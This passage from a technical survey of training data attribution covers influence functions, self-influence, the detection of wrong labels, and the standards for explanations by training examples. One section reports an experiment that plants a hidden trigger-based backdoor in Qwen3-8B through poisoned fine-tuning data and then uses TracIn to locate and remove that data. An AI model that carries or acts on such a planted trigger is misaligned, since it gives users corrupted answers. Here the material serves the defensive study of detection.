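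Using a trusted set can take less computation than using self-influence. The influence formula is linear in the query's gradient, so we can sum the gradients of all the trusted examples and multiply the result by the inverse Hessian once. For self-influence, every training example is its own query, so we have to multiply each example's gradient by the inverse Hessian separately.

### Why a wrong label has high self-influence

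If we use a training example z as its own query and drop the minus sign, the influence formula becomes

∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This is the squared length of the example's gradient, with extra weight on the flat directions.

The gradient of a mislabelled example stays large because the other examples stop the model from fitting the wrong label. Suppose a picture of a dog has the label "cat". Raising the probability of "cat" for this picture would also raise it for similar pictures labelled "dog", which would increase their losses. Training settles where the opposing gradients balance, and the model still fits the mislabelled picture badly.

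The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows this balance. At the estimate of 4, the curvature is 1 and the four numbers have these scores:

| Number | Gradient | Loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | −6 | 18 | 36 |

The gradient on the 10 cancels the sum of the other three gradients. If the 10 is a typing error for 1, ranking by self-influence puts it first. But self-influence is exactly twice the loss here, so sorting by loss gives the same order, and training already computes the loss.

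### When self-influence and loss disagree

In a classifier, the two orders can differ because the loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, a study of how gradients change while a network memorises wrong labels, write out the gradient for the last layer. Let p be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes, e_y a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and h the input to the last layer, with an extra 1 for the bias. The gradient consists of every entry of p − e_y times every entry of h, so its squared length is

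‖p − e_y‖² × ‖h‖².

Suppose there are ten classes, and the model gives the labelled class a probability of 10% on each of two pictures, so both have a loss of about 2.3. On the first picture, the model gives the other 90% to a single class, so ‖p − e_y‖² is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. On the second, it spreads the 90% evenly over the other nine classes, which gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If h has the same length for both, the first picture has the larger gradient. This is useful because confident disagreement with the label suggests that the label is wrong, while an even spread suggests that the picture is hard to recognise.

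The inverse Hessian can make self-influence worse at finding errors, because it raises the scores of rare examples. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and is trained on 1,000 examples with squared error and a weight decay of 0.0001. The first parameter is the model's prediction for 999 of the examples, of which 998 are correctly labelled 1 and one is wrongly labelled −1. The second parameter is its prediction for the remaining example, which is rare and correctly labelled 1.

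| Example | Prediction | Loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, wrong label | 1.00 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rare, correct label | 0.91 | 0.004 | 7.5 |

Sorting by loss puts the wrong label first, while sorting by self-influence puts the rare example first. The rare example's score is correct, because the model would predict 0 for it if it were left out of training. High self-influence means that the model's prediction on an example depends heavily on having trained on that example. Many wrong labels have high self-influence, but so do correct examples that resemble nothing else in the data, and deleting those would remove the model's only training data on such cases.

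### Why sorting tolerates inaccurate scores

A ranking can be good at finding wrong labels even if its estimates of influence are very inaccurate. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong, and the scores are pure noise except that wrong labels score two standard deviations higher on average. About 88% of the highest-scoring tenth of examples would have wrong labels, although the scores contain no information about which wrong labels do more damage.

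Self-influence is also less sensitive to errors in the curvature than an ordinary influence score. Suppose a query's gradient is (1, 1) and a training example's is (1, −0.8). If the curvature is 1 in both directions, their influence score, without the minus sign, is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the curvature in the first direction is really 2, the score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so an error of a factor of two in one direction reverses the sign. The same error only changes the training example's self-influence from 1.14 to 1.64. As long as the estimated curvature is positive, self-influence is a sum of positive terms, so they can't cancel.

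A trusted set also helps by averaging out errors. If the error in each score is ten times as large as the real effect, the score for a single query is nearly worthless. Averaging over 5,000 queries shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 71, to a seventh of the average effect. Errors that all the queries share, such as those from a badly estimated inverse, don't shrink.

Mistakes also do less harm when someone checks the results. If a flagged label turns out to be right, the reviewer has lost a few seconds, whereas a person who receives a wrong explanation of a prediction usually has no way to tell that it is wrong.

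### Tests with planted errors

Koh and Liang flipped some of the labels in a collection of emails used to train a logistic regression spam filter. They simulated a reviewer who works down a ranked list of the emails and corrects any wrong label. Ranking by self-influence repaired the data faster than ranking by training loss or checking at random.

Garima and colleagues ran a similar test on a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. TracIn's self-influence score multiplies the squared length of an example's gradient at each checkpoint by the learning rate, then adds up the results. They found wrong labels faster with this score than with influence functions.

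Panda and colleagues reached a similar result with newer methods. They gave a random 20% of MNIST images wrong labels, trained a network with one hidden layer, and measured what share of the wrong labels a reviewer would find while working down each method's ranking. Their own hypothesis-testing method, f-INE, performed about as well as TracIn and beat influence functions by 3.8% on average. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, f-INE and TracIn were again close, and f-INE beat influence functions by 14.0%.

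TracIn doesn't use the Hessian, so these results are not evidence that weighting by inverse curvature helps find wrong labels in a network. They don't show that it hurts either, because TracIn also had the advantage of many checkpoints. Panda and colleagues didn't include training loss in the comparison.

Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST images by self-influence, without altering any labels, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. For example, two images labelled 3 looked more like badly written 8s. This is a striking result for such a clean dataset, but they knew that the images came from the top of the list. They also argue that self-influence is a better guide than simple measures such as the loss, but they didn't check how many of the 20 images with the highest loss were wrongly labelled or ambiguous.

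### Is training loss just as good?

Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, using three time-series datasets: a synthetic anomaly-detection task, the pen movements of handwritten characters, and a two-class dataset called FordB. They flipped 10%, 25% or 50% of the labels, trained a network, and counted how many flipped labels appeared near the top of each ranking.

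They ranked examples by influence in six ways. The score covered either one class or all classes together, and the list started with the lowest scores, the highest scores or the largest in either direction. These are the shares of flipped labels found when 10% of the labels were wrong and the reviewer checked 10% of the data:

| Data | Training examples | Training loss | Best of six influence rankings | Random |
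|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 45,000 | 94.1% | 84.4% | 9.4% |
| Characters | 1,383 | 87.7% | 81.2% | 8.7% |
| FordB | 2,520 | 70.9% | 45.7% | 11.4% |

Ranking examples by training loss found more of the errors on all three datasets than the best of six influence rankings, even though that best ranking was chosen knowing which labels were wrong. The best influence ranking was not the same for every dataset, and the kind that did best on the other two found only 29.1% of the errors on FordB.

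Mercier and colleagues report one exception, when the network had failed to learn the task. With half of the anomaly labels flipped, the network classified only 17% of test examples correctly. A reviewer who checked half the data would have found 83.1% of the errors with the best influence ranking and 16.9% with training loss. They took this as a sign that influence functions depend less on whether the network has learned the concept.

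A simpler explanation is that the network had learned the task backwards. With two classes, 17% accuracy means it gave the opposite answer 83% of the time, so it fitted most of the flipped labels well. Checking the lowest losses first would have found 83.1% of the errors too. The influence rankings ran in both directions, so one of them was bound to work here, but a reviewer wouldn't know which one to use.

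The influence scores did find some errors that the loss missed. On the character data, combining the loss with one of the influence rankings raised the share of errors found from 87.7% to 89.9%. Mercier and colleagues chose the best combinations after seeing the results, so the real gain is probably smaller.

These experiments are small and only cover time series. The influence rankings also appear to use an example's effect on other examples rather than its self-influence, so they don't directly contradict Koh and Liang's result. Still, training loss needs no extra computation, while Mercier and colleagues found influence functions extremely slow. Anyone proposing an influence method for finding wrong labels should therefore show that it beats training loss on the same network.

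### Harm to a trusted set

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested the trusted-set procedure on a larger network. They trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had random wrong labels, and kept 5,000 correctly labelled images as the trusted set. They compared LiSSA, TracIn and a dot product of gradients at the final checkpoint, all computed on the last part of the network.

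They also varied what counts as harm. The usual choice is a rise in the loss on the trusted images. The alternatives were a fall in the network's raw score for the correct class (before it turns the scores into probabilities), or a fall in the margin between that score and the highest score for any other class. These are the shares of wrong labels among the top tenth of the images:

| Method | Loss | Raw score | Margin |
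|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.514 |
| TracIn | 0.537 | 0.831 | 0.704 |
| LiSSA | 0.651 | 0.492 | 0.781 |

In a random list, about 0.2 of the examples would be mislabelled. LiSSA did better than TracIn when both used the usual loss, but TracIn did better when each method used its best measure. TracIn's 0.831 corresponds to about 3,740 of the roughly 9,000 wrong labels, and even a perfect list of this length could contain only half of them.

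The gradient of the loss may explain why TracIn improved so much with the raw score. When the network is confident and right about a trusted image, p is close to e_y and the gradient of the loss is close to zero. The loss-based ranking therefore depends mostly on the few trusted images that the network gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. The raw score doesn't include this gradient, so all 5,000 images affect the ranking. But this doesn't explain why the raw score made LiSSA worse.

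Li and colleagues could identify the best measure because they had planted the errors themselves. Someone with an ordinary dataset doesn't know which labels are wrong and could easily pick a measure that does badly. They could plant some wrong labels on purpose and see which measure finds them, though real errors may behave differently.

The right measure also depends on the kind of error. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation copied from a different question. Rankings based on the answer had an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94 for finding the wrong answers, compared with about 0.1 for a random order. Rankings based on the loss over the explanation got only 0.11 to 0.13. For finding the copied explanations, the gradient dot product scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24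 with the answer margin.

Another of their results suggests that much of the signal on images comes from the difference between the network's prediction and the label. When Li and colleagues used only the similarity between the network's internal representations of training and trusted images, without the training labels, they found hardly more errors than chance. When they multiplied this similarity by the gradient of the training loss with respect to the network's outputs, which is p − e_y for the usual loss, the share of wrong labels in the top tenth rose from 0.22 to 0.43.

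Training loss measures the same disagreement, but Li and colleagues didn't test it as a way of finding wrong labels. They also didn't test self-influence or confident learning, an established method that finds likely label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities. So we can't tell how much the 5,000 verified labels and the influence calculation added.

### Does deleting the flagged examples help?

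Li and colleagues also deleted the top of each list, retrained the network from scratch and measured its test accuracy. These are the average changes in percentage points over three seeds:

| Ranking | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −2.6 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| TracIn, loss | −2.0 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| TracIn, raw score | −1.6 | +1.5 | +3.2 |
| LiSSA, loss | −1.3 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
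| LiSSA, margin | −1.5 | +1.2 | +2.2 |

Deleting the top 1% lowered accuracy for every method, although 81% to over 99% of the images that TracIn and LiSSA placed there had wrong labels. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the instability of such a small group. But deleting a random 1% lowered accuracy more than deleting a random 10%, which is hard to explain by the missing data. The retrained networks may have done worse than the originals by chance.

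The comparison with random deletion is more informative because it removes any such difference that all the retrained networks share. Compared with random deletion of the same size, TracIn with the raw score gained 1.0 points at 1%, 2.3 at 5% and 4.9 at 10%. The method seems to help, and the benefit grows with the number of wrong labels deleted, at least up to a tenth of the data.

Mercier and colleagues found that correcting the flagged labels in the anomaly data improved the network, but deleting the flagged examples without reviewing them generally didn't. Flagged examples always include some with correct labels, which deletion removes and a reviewer would keep.

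### Labels that the network has memorised

A large network trained for long enough can fit wrong labels too. Suppose that, for a mislabelled example, the network first gives the labelled class 10% and one other class 90%, and after more training gives them 99.5% and 0.5%. Then ‖p − e_y‖² falls from 1.62 to 0.00005 and the loss also becomes tiny, so the example can drop from the top of both rankings.

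This may explain a pattern in Li and colleagues' tests on other networks. They trained ResNet-18 for 40 passes through the data and the other networks for 100. The table gives each method's average precision over the whole ranking, using the best of the three measures for each network:

| Network | Passes | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
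| ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| VGG-19 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| MobileNetV2 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Random order would give 0.20. The gradient dot product and LiSSA use only the final network, and both did worse after longer training, falling almost to chance on MobileNetV2. TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, from before the network had fitted the wrong labels, and it did better on the other three networks than on ResNet-18. The networks also differ in design and learning rate, so memorisation isn't the only possible cause.

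At each pass through the training data, Bathula and Joshi measured how many different directions the examples' last-layer gradients spread over, and scored each example by how much that number would fall without it. This score measures spread rather than influence, but it uses the same gradients. With half of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, the spread grew while ResNet-18 was memorising the wrong labels and shrank afterwards. At the peak, 95% of the 100 highest-scoring examples had wrong labels, but the scores identified wrong labels less well later in training. Finding the peak doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong, so a similar check could help to choose a checkpoint for self-influence.

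They also compared mislabelled examples that the network had memorised with the correctly labelled examples that had the highest losses. The median score was 0.071 for the mislabelled examples and close to zero for the correctly labelled ones. The direction of a gradient may therefore help to separate the two groups, which its size alone can't do.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Random wrong labels are unusually easy to find because they contradict each other. If annotators repeat the same mistake, the network learns it. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and four copies of 10, where every 10 is an error. The mean is 6.57. The self-influences of 1, 2 and 3 are 31.0, 20.9 and 12.8, while each 10 has 11.8. Every correct number ranks above the errors, and sorting by loss gives the same order.

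Human errors probably fall between these extremes, since people tend to confuse classes that look alike. Bathula and Joshi tested their measure on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. They found that 94% of the 100 highest-scoring examples had wrong labels, so human errors can show up clearly in the gradients. But most tests of influence scores used random errors, so their results may be too optimistic for real data.

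When errors follow a pattern, an influence score for the right query can find errors that self-influence and loss would miss. Li and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen3-8B a hidden rule. Of the 5,000 training questions, 500 combined a certain context with a trigger phrase and had a wrong answer. Another 500 had the trigger in a different context and the right answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new questions that had both the context and the trigger.

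The length of each example's gradient, the core of self-influence, barely helped to find the planted examples, with an average precision of 0.115 compared with 0.105 for a random order. TracIn reached 0.87 when the queries contained both the context and the trigger and the measure was the raw score of the planted answer. After Li and colleagues deleted TracIn's 500 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again, the model gave the planted answer only 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% after deleting exactly the 500 planted examples.

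This result is the best argument for using influence scores to clean data, but it depended on the choice of method, model and queries. The gradient dot product, TRAK and LESS all had an average precision below 0.25 on this task. TracIn's fell to 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned the rule less thoroughly. The queries also need to show the bad behaviour. On queries without the trigger, no method got above 0.31, so someone who hadn't yet noticed the problem would probably not have found its source.

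### From a bad label to a bad prediction

Self-influence can't explain a prediction on a new input, because that input doesn't appear in the formula. It may correctly flag a picture of a dog labelled "cat", but it doesn't show whether that picture caused the network to mistake another dog for a cat. A trusted-set score involves other inputs, but it combines thousands of them, and the total can be right even if the scores for most single queries are wrong.

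The experiment with the hidden rule comes closer to an explanation. Its queries all showed the same failure, and deleting the top-ranked examples almost eliminated that failure. But Li and colleagues deleted 500 examples at once, so we can't tell which of them a particular wrong answer depended on. The BERT removal test has the same limitation.

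## What should an explanation by training examples establish?

Suppose a bank's network refuses someone a loan, and the bank explains the refusal by naming ten past borrowers from the training data. Retraining without any one of the ten might have led to the same refusal. They might still be the borrowers who most resemble the applicant, or include a record that somebody entered wrongly. Whether this is a good explanation depends on what it is meant to establish, and researchers have defended or assumed at least six standards:

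- what the model would have predicted after retraining without the example;
- how the finished model would respond to a small change involving the example;
- what training on such data tends to produce, with and without the example;
- whether the examples contain evidence for the output;
- whether acting on the examples fixes the model;
- whether the explanation helps people to understand the model or decide better.

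### Three choices behind an influence score

Several of these standards compare the trained model with a hypothetical one. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues argue that such a comparison is undefined until we choose three things:

- a behaviour, which is the number to measure on the query, such as its loss or the score of one answer;
- an intervention on the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight;
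- a counterfactual training process, which turns the intervention into a new model, for instance by full retraining or by a single gradient step.

Let B be the chosen behaviour, θ̂ the trained model's parameters, and θ′ the parameters that the chosen process produces after the intervention. The influence of the example on query q is then

E[B(q, θ′) − B(q, θ̂)],

where E is an average over any randomness in training. The usual methods make different choices:

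| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any measure on the query | Remove the example | Retrain |
| Influence function | Loss | Add a tiny amount of weight | Find the new optimum nearby |
| TracIn | Loss | Add weight | Add up effects along the training run |
| Gradient dot product | Loss | Add weight | Take one gradient step |
| Representation similarity | Model's output | Add an artificial loss | Take one gradient step |

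Two methods can therefore disagree even if neither makes an error. An approximation error is the gap between an estimate and its target, so it is defined only once we have chosen the target.

Representation similarity involves no training, but it belongs in this table because we can construct a training step whose effect it measures. Suppose a model has output w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features, and we add the artificial loss −w · φ(z) for a training example z. One gradient step on this loss at learning rate η changes w by ηφ(z), so the output on the query q rises by η φ(q) · φ(z), which is η times the similarity. The similarity is therefore an exact influence score for an intervention that pushes up the output on z whatever its label. We can make many scores exact in this way if we have enough freedom to choose the intervention, so we still need a reason to care about the comparison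 that makes a score exact.

### Exact scores that disagree

Li and colleagues used logistic regression on FashionMNIST to separate disagreement from error. This model has a single optimum with weight decay, and they could compute most of the quantities almost exactly. They trained on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of them for each of 1,000 queries, changing one of the three choices at a time.

They compared rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. These are some of the results:

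| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall correlation | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the strongest other class | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw score of the class | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% |
| Training process | One gradient step and five | 0.957 | 91% |
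| Training process | One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 38% |

Only about 70% of pairs stayed in the same order when the raw score was measured instead of the loss. If the loss is an average over the 20,000 pictures, giving an example an extra weight of 0.1 is equivalent to adding about 2,000 copies of it, so it's unsurprising that this ranks examples differently than removal does.

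The inverse-Hessian response in the bottom row is a derivative with damping rather than an exactly computed finite change. Damping is unlikely to have caused the disagreement, though, because it makes the inverse Hessian more like the identity, and so makes the response more like that of a gradient step. The two rankings also agree better at the top than the correlation suggests, sharing 38% of their top 5%, compared with 5% by chance.

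A similar test on a small convolutional network is harder to interpret. The correlation between the effects of removing an example and of giving it extra weight was close to zero, and the two measurements agreed on whether an example helped or hurt only 5% to 11% of the time, whereas random signs would agree half the time. Something seems to have affected all the measurements together, perhaps the further training needed to find each new optimum. The logistic regression results are better evidence that exact scores can disagree, but they don't show how much of the disagreement on deep networks has this cause.

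### Explaining the answer or the reasoning

The choice of behaviour matters most when an output has several parts. Li and colleagues planted wrong answers and copied explanations in Qwen3-8B's training data. They found the wrong answers by measuring the answer, and the bad explanations by measuring the explanation. In one planted error, the explanation correctly gave a car key's length as 2 inches, but the answer was 2 feet.

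The pattern also held on two other models. On Gemma-2-9B, average precision reached 0.96 for wrong answers and 0.76 for bad explanations, using a suitable measure for each. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.97 and 0.73. The loss on the whole response was worse at finding wrong answers than a measure of the answer alone, probably because it averages over every word and the answer is only one of them.

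"Why did the model produce this output?" is too vague a question for an influence method. The investigator has to decide whether to explain the choice of answer or the reasoning given with it.

Even for a single answer, the result depends on which answer's score we measure. In Li and colleagues' test with a hidden rule, TracIn found most of the planted examples when it measured influence on the wrong answer's score. When it measured influence on the right answer's score for the same queries, its average precision was only 0.06. A random order would give about 0.10 and the worst possible order about 0.05, so the planted examples must have been near the bottom of the list. This makes sense because they lower the right answer's score. Someone who wanted to know why the model had missed the right answer would have had to read the list from the bottom to find the cause.

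### Retraining without the example

Koh and Liang introduced influence functions to neural networks as an estimate of the effect of retraining without an example, and most tests since have used that effect as the standard. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) gives it as the field's formal definition of attribution, but criticises the field for relying on it. The standard is a natural one, since when we say that a model made a prediction because of an example, we usually mean that the prediction would have been different without it.

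Its most serious problem has nothing to do with noise or approximation. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each query the label of the most similar training example. Suppose that two identical examples labelled A are the closest to a query, and the next closest is labelled B:

| Copies of the A example in the training data | Label given to the query |
|---|---|
| Two | A |
| One | A |
| None | B |

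Suppose a training set contains two copies of an example, and a classifier's predicted label changes only if both are removed. Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of zero, even though the prediction depends on them. These scores are exact, so a better estimator of leave-one-out would also give zero.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two fires reach a house together and either alone would have destroyed it, removing just one would not have saved the house. On a simple counterfactual theory, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, so neither fire caused the damage. One reply is to accept this and say that the two fires together caused it.

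Another reply is to weaken the test. Under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test from legal theory, a condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the effect and would not have been enough without it. One copy of the A example, together with the B example, is enough to produce the label A. Without that copy, the B example would produce the label B, so each copy counts as a cause.

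This gives the right result for two copies, but it doesn't measure how much each cause matters. In a dataset with 5,000 pictures of dogs, almost any picture might be a necessary part of some small subset that is enough to produce the label "dog", so nearly all of them could count as causes of one prediction.

The Shapley value does give a measure, by averaging the effect of adding an example over every order in which we could add the training data. Whichever of the two copies comes first produces the label A, so each gets half the credit. With 1,000 copies, each would get a thousandth, and a ranking could then put all of them below a minor example that has no duplicates.

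### Attribution to groups

If the two copies matter only together, we can attribute the prediction to the pair. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023), which passes a neural network's features to simpler classifiers, considers which training data someone would need to remove to change a decision. A person can use that data to contest the decision. For the query above, the smallest such group is the two copies, and we can find it by removing neighbours in order of distance. The search is much harder in a neural network. A training set of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and the group may be far larger than a pair.

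Adding up influence scores avoids the search but can badly underestimate a group of duplicates. Take a model with one parameter θ that has a weight-decay penalty of ½ × 0.1 × θ², and give it copies of an example with loss ½(θ − 1)²:

| Copies | Trained θ | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.048 |

With two copies, the influence function predicts that removing one would lower θ by 0.023, and therefore that removing both would lower it by 0.045. The actual drops are 0.043 and 0.952, so the estimate is about half the true effect for one removal and a twentieth for both.

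The errors can also put groups in the wrong order. If another parameter depended in the same way on a single example with no copy, the predicted drop for that example would be 0.083, almost twice the prediction for the pair. Its real drop would be 0.909, slightly smaller than the pair's. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that summed scores often ranked groups well on real datasets even when they misestimated the size of the effects, but showed that this need not hold in general.

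Tailor and colleagues avoid the sum by scoring a whole group at once. They replace the network with a Gaussian process, a model that attaches a variance to each prediction, and score a group by

½ ln(variance without the group / variance with all the data).

The table's last column gives this variance for a prediction of θ, if we treat the weight decay as a prior with variance 1 and give the labels a noise variance of 0.1. Removing one copy loses ½ ln(0.091/0.048) = 0.32 units of information, while removing both loses 1.52. The score for the pair accounts for having nothing left to replace them, which the sum of two single scores does not.

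Computing this for every possible group is infeasible, so Tailor and colleagues use a related score that starts without any training data. At each step, they add the example that most reduces the remaining variance. The first copy reduces it from 1 to 0.091, and the second would reduce it only a little more, so the next example on the list will probably be a different one. This stops near-duplicates from filling the list, but it can also make the list unsuitable for contesting a decision. If the list includes only one of two copies, removing everything on it may leave the decision unchanged.

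The method also ignores labels, because the variance depends only on the inputs. A neighbour labelled B would get the same score as one with identical inputs labelled A. The score can identify the examples that make a prediction certain, but not the ones that favour a particular answer.

Research on explanations that highlight parts of the input has a similar split. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that highlighting some words can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. Tests of these claims can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Training examples can be read in the same two ways, since one copy is enough for the label A even though the label doesn't depend on that copy.

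### A small change to the finished model

Bae and colleagues use the PBRF, and Schioppa and colleagues use tests over a few further training steps, to judge influence scores by how the finished model responds to a change. This is the standard that the formula fits best. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) raise the obvious objection: "Who would want to introduce an infinitesimal change in the weight" of a training example?

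A derivative can be useful even when no one wants to make the tiny change it describes. An engineer can use one to find which part of a bridge is most sensitive to a load. A derivative also has the advantage of describing the model in use, whereas retraining produces a different model, which may differ for reasons unrelated to the change in training data.

The reply works if we treat the score as a measure of sensitivity. In the one-parameter model, the response to each copy is small because the other copy supports the same value of θ. The model could still have learned a lot from the pair. Anyone who presents local scores as an explanation should therefore make clear that a low score doesn't mean an example was unimportant in training.

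### What training tends to produce

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* instead compares the outputs of many training runs with and without an example. The average in Li and colleagues' formula allows the same approach. One objection is that the loan applicant received a decision from only one model.

But suppose that half of the networks trained on the same data would have approved the loan. The applicant could reasonably complain that the decision depended partly on chance, and no list of past borrowers would reveal that. So this standard can supplement an explanation of the model in use, but not replace it.

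Averaging makes the choice of behaviour more important. With one retrained model per example, loss and probability always rank the examples in the same order, because a lower probability of the correct answer means a higher loss. Li and colleagues prove this for any pair of measures that rise and fall together. It can fail for averages over runs. Suppose that the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 when it trains on all the data:

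| Example removed | Probability after retraining | Average fall in probability | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 in every run | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Y | 0.9 in half the runs, 0.2 in the rest | 0.40 | 0.81 |

X matters more than Y if we measure probability, but less if we measure loss. We could not decide which measure to use by doing more training runs. Loss gives more weight to runs in which the probability is very low, so the choice depends on how much those runs matter to us.

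### Evidence for the output

When a language model states a fact, a user may only want to know where it comes from. Mucsányi and colleagues imagine the user asking, "Did you just make this up?" Fact tracing tries to answer that question by retrieving training texts that state the fact, as in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests.

A text can state a fact without having affected the model, so retrieving it doesn't explain the output. Defenders of this standard can reply that a user checking an answer needs a trustworthy source and needn't care how the model learned it. Both points seem right, because they concern different tasks. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explaining why a model behaved as it did from justifying the behaviour as correct. A text that states the fact helps to justify the answer, even if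 it didn't affect the model.

The difference between evidence and causes matters most when the output is wrong. The training data may contain no good evidence for a wrong output, but the output still has causes, which a developer would want to find. Evidence is therefore a good standard for a search tool that accompanies a language model, but a poor one for diagnosing the model's mistakes.

### Fixing the model

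Mucsányi and colleagues argue in their textbook that agreement with retraining is only a proxy if the aim is to debug a model. They give the example of a self-driving car that has killed a pedestrian. In their view, the developers need to find the data responsible for the wrong predictions, and needn't care whether the method for finding it approximates retraining.

One objection is that a method can find useful repairs without measuring influence accurately. The textbook reproduces results from an earlier paper, *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, in which several methods searched for mislabelled digits by self-influence on a convolutional network:

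| Method | Average precision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 4,900 seconds |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions of strong curvature | 92.9% | 1.9 seconds |
| Random projection to 100 dimensions, no curvature | 93.9% | 1.9 seconds |
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 98.7% | 42 seconds |

The random projection ignores the curvature of the loss, so it doesn't approximate the influence formula. It still found wrong labels about as well as Arnoldi, which does approximate the formula. Success at finding wrong labels is therefore very weak evidence that the scores explain any prediction.

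The car example also raises a causal question, because finding data that would help prevent another crash does not establish which data was "responsible" for the first. Training on more pictures of pedestrians might fix the car whatever the original cause. Schioppa and colleagues' experiments had the same problem, since relabelled examples could correct a prediction without having caused the error.

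The developers can reply that they can test a repair by correcting the suspected records and retraining the model. If the failure is gone and nothing else has got worse, they have achieved their aim. That is a strong reply for developers, but a court deciding who was at fault would still need to know the cause.

### Helping people understand or decide

An accurate explanation is of little use if people misunderstand it. Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if it gives a person a coherent mental model, one that further observations of the system don't contradict. They regard accuracy about the system's inner workings as useful for this but not necessary.

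Their analysis of influence functions shows how easily people could misinterpret them. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a cat as a carnivore, and the most influential training example is a picture of a tiger. A person might conclude that the classifier recognises members of the cat family, or that it relies on striped fur. Now suppose that it wrongly labels a lion as a non-carnivore, and the explanation is the same tiger. A person might then treat the tiger as a contrast and ask what it has that the lion lacks. A person can't tell from the explanation which interpretation is right, because it doesn't include what the classifier has learned about the two pictures.

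Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) raise a similar concern in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanations by example. If two objects are both red and round, a person may assume that the model is using colour when it is using shape. The survey also cites user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. The combination is a little worrying, since a convincing explanation that people misread could do more harm than an obscure one.

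Nguyen and colleagues asked potential users what they would want. They first interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health care, recruitment and autonomous vehicles. None of them had heard of training data attribution. Those who built models saw training data as central to their work, but most of those who only used models had little interest in it. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), an earlier report of similar interviews, also found that developers and end users had different priorities.

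The researchers then surveyed 31 people with experience of developing models. Each participant imagined debugging two systems, one that identified birds and one that scored applicants for credit. For a wrong prediction in each, they adjusted a tool that displayed relevant training examples, and submitted the settings they found most useful. Across both tasks, they chose:

| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
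| What to do with the examples | Add weight 39%, remove 38%, change the label 23% |
| What to measure | Loss 48%, probability of the true class 26%, probability of the predicted class 26% |
| How many examples to show | One 0%, two to nine 36%, ten 64% |

No participant chose to see only one training example, and only the preference for ten was statistically significant. Ten was the most they could choose, so some might have wanted more. Participants said that a group of examples gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their own idea of what had gone wrong. Someone who suspected that the data lacked variety, for example, would want to add examples rather than remove them.

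These developers preferred to see ten examples, whereas most of the literature tries to estimate leave-one-out for a single example. However, their preference doesn't show that people understand a model better with ten. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. Some participants also submitted whichever setting improved performance most, so their choices may not reflect what helped them understand the error.

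People's preferences can't show whether explanations by training examples improve decisions. *Wrapper Boxes* leaves tests with users to future work. A useful experiment would show some people the training examples ranked highest by influence and others the examples most similar to the input, then ask both groups to predict the model's answers on new inputs or to find the source of an error. If the first group did no better, the influence calculation would have given them no benefit over similarity, even if it was accurate.

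### Does a poor match with retraining disqualify an explanation?

The answer differs between the six standards:

| Standard | Does a poor match disqualify the scores? | More relevant test |
|---|---|---|
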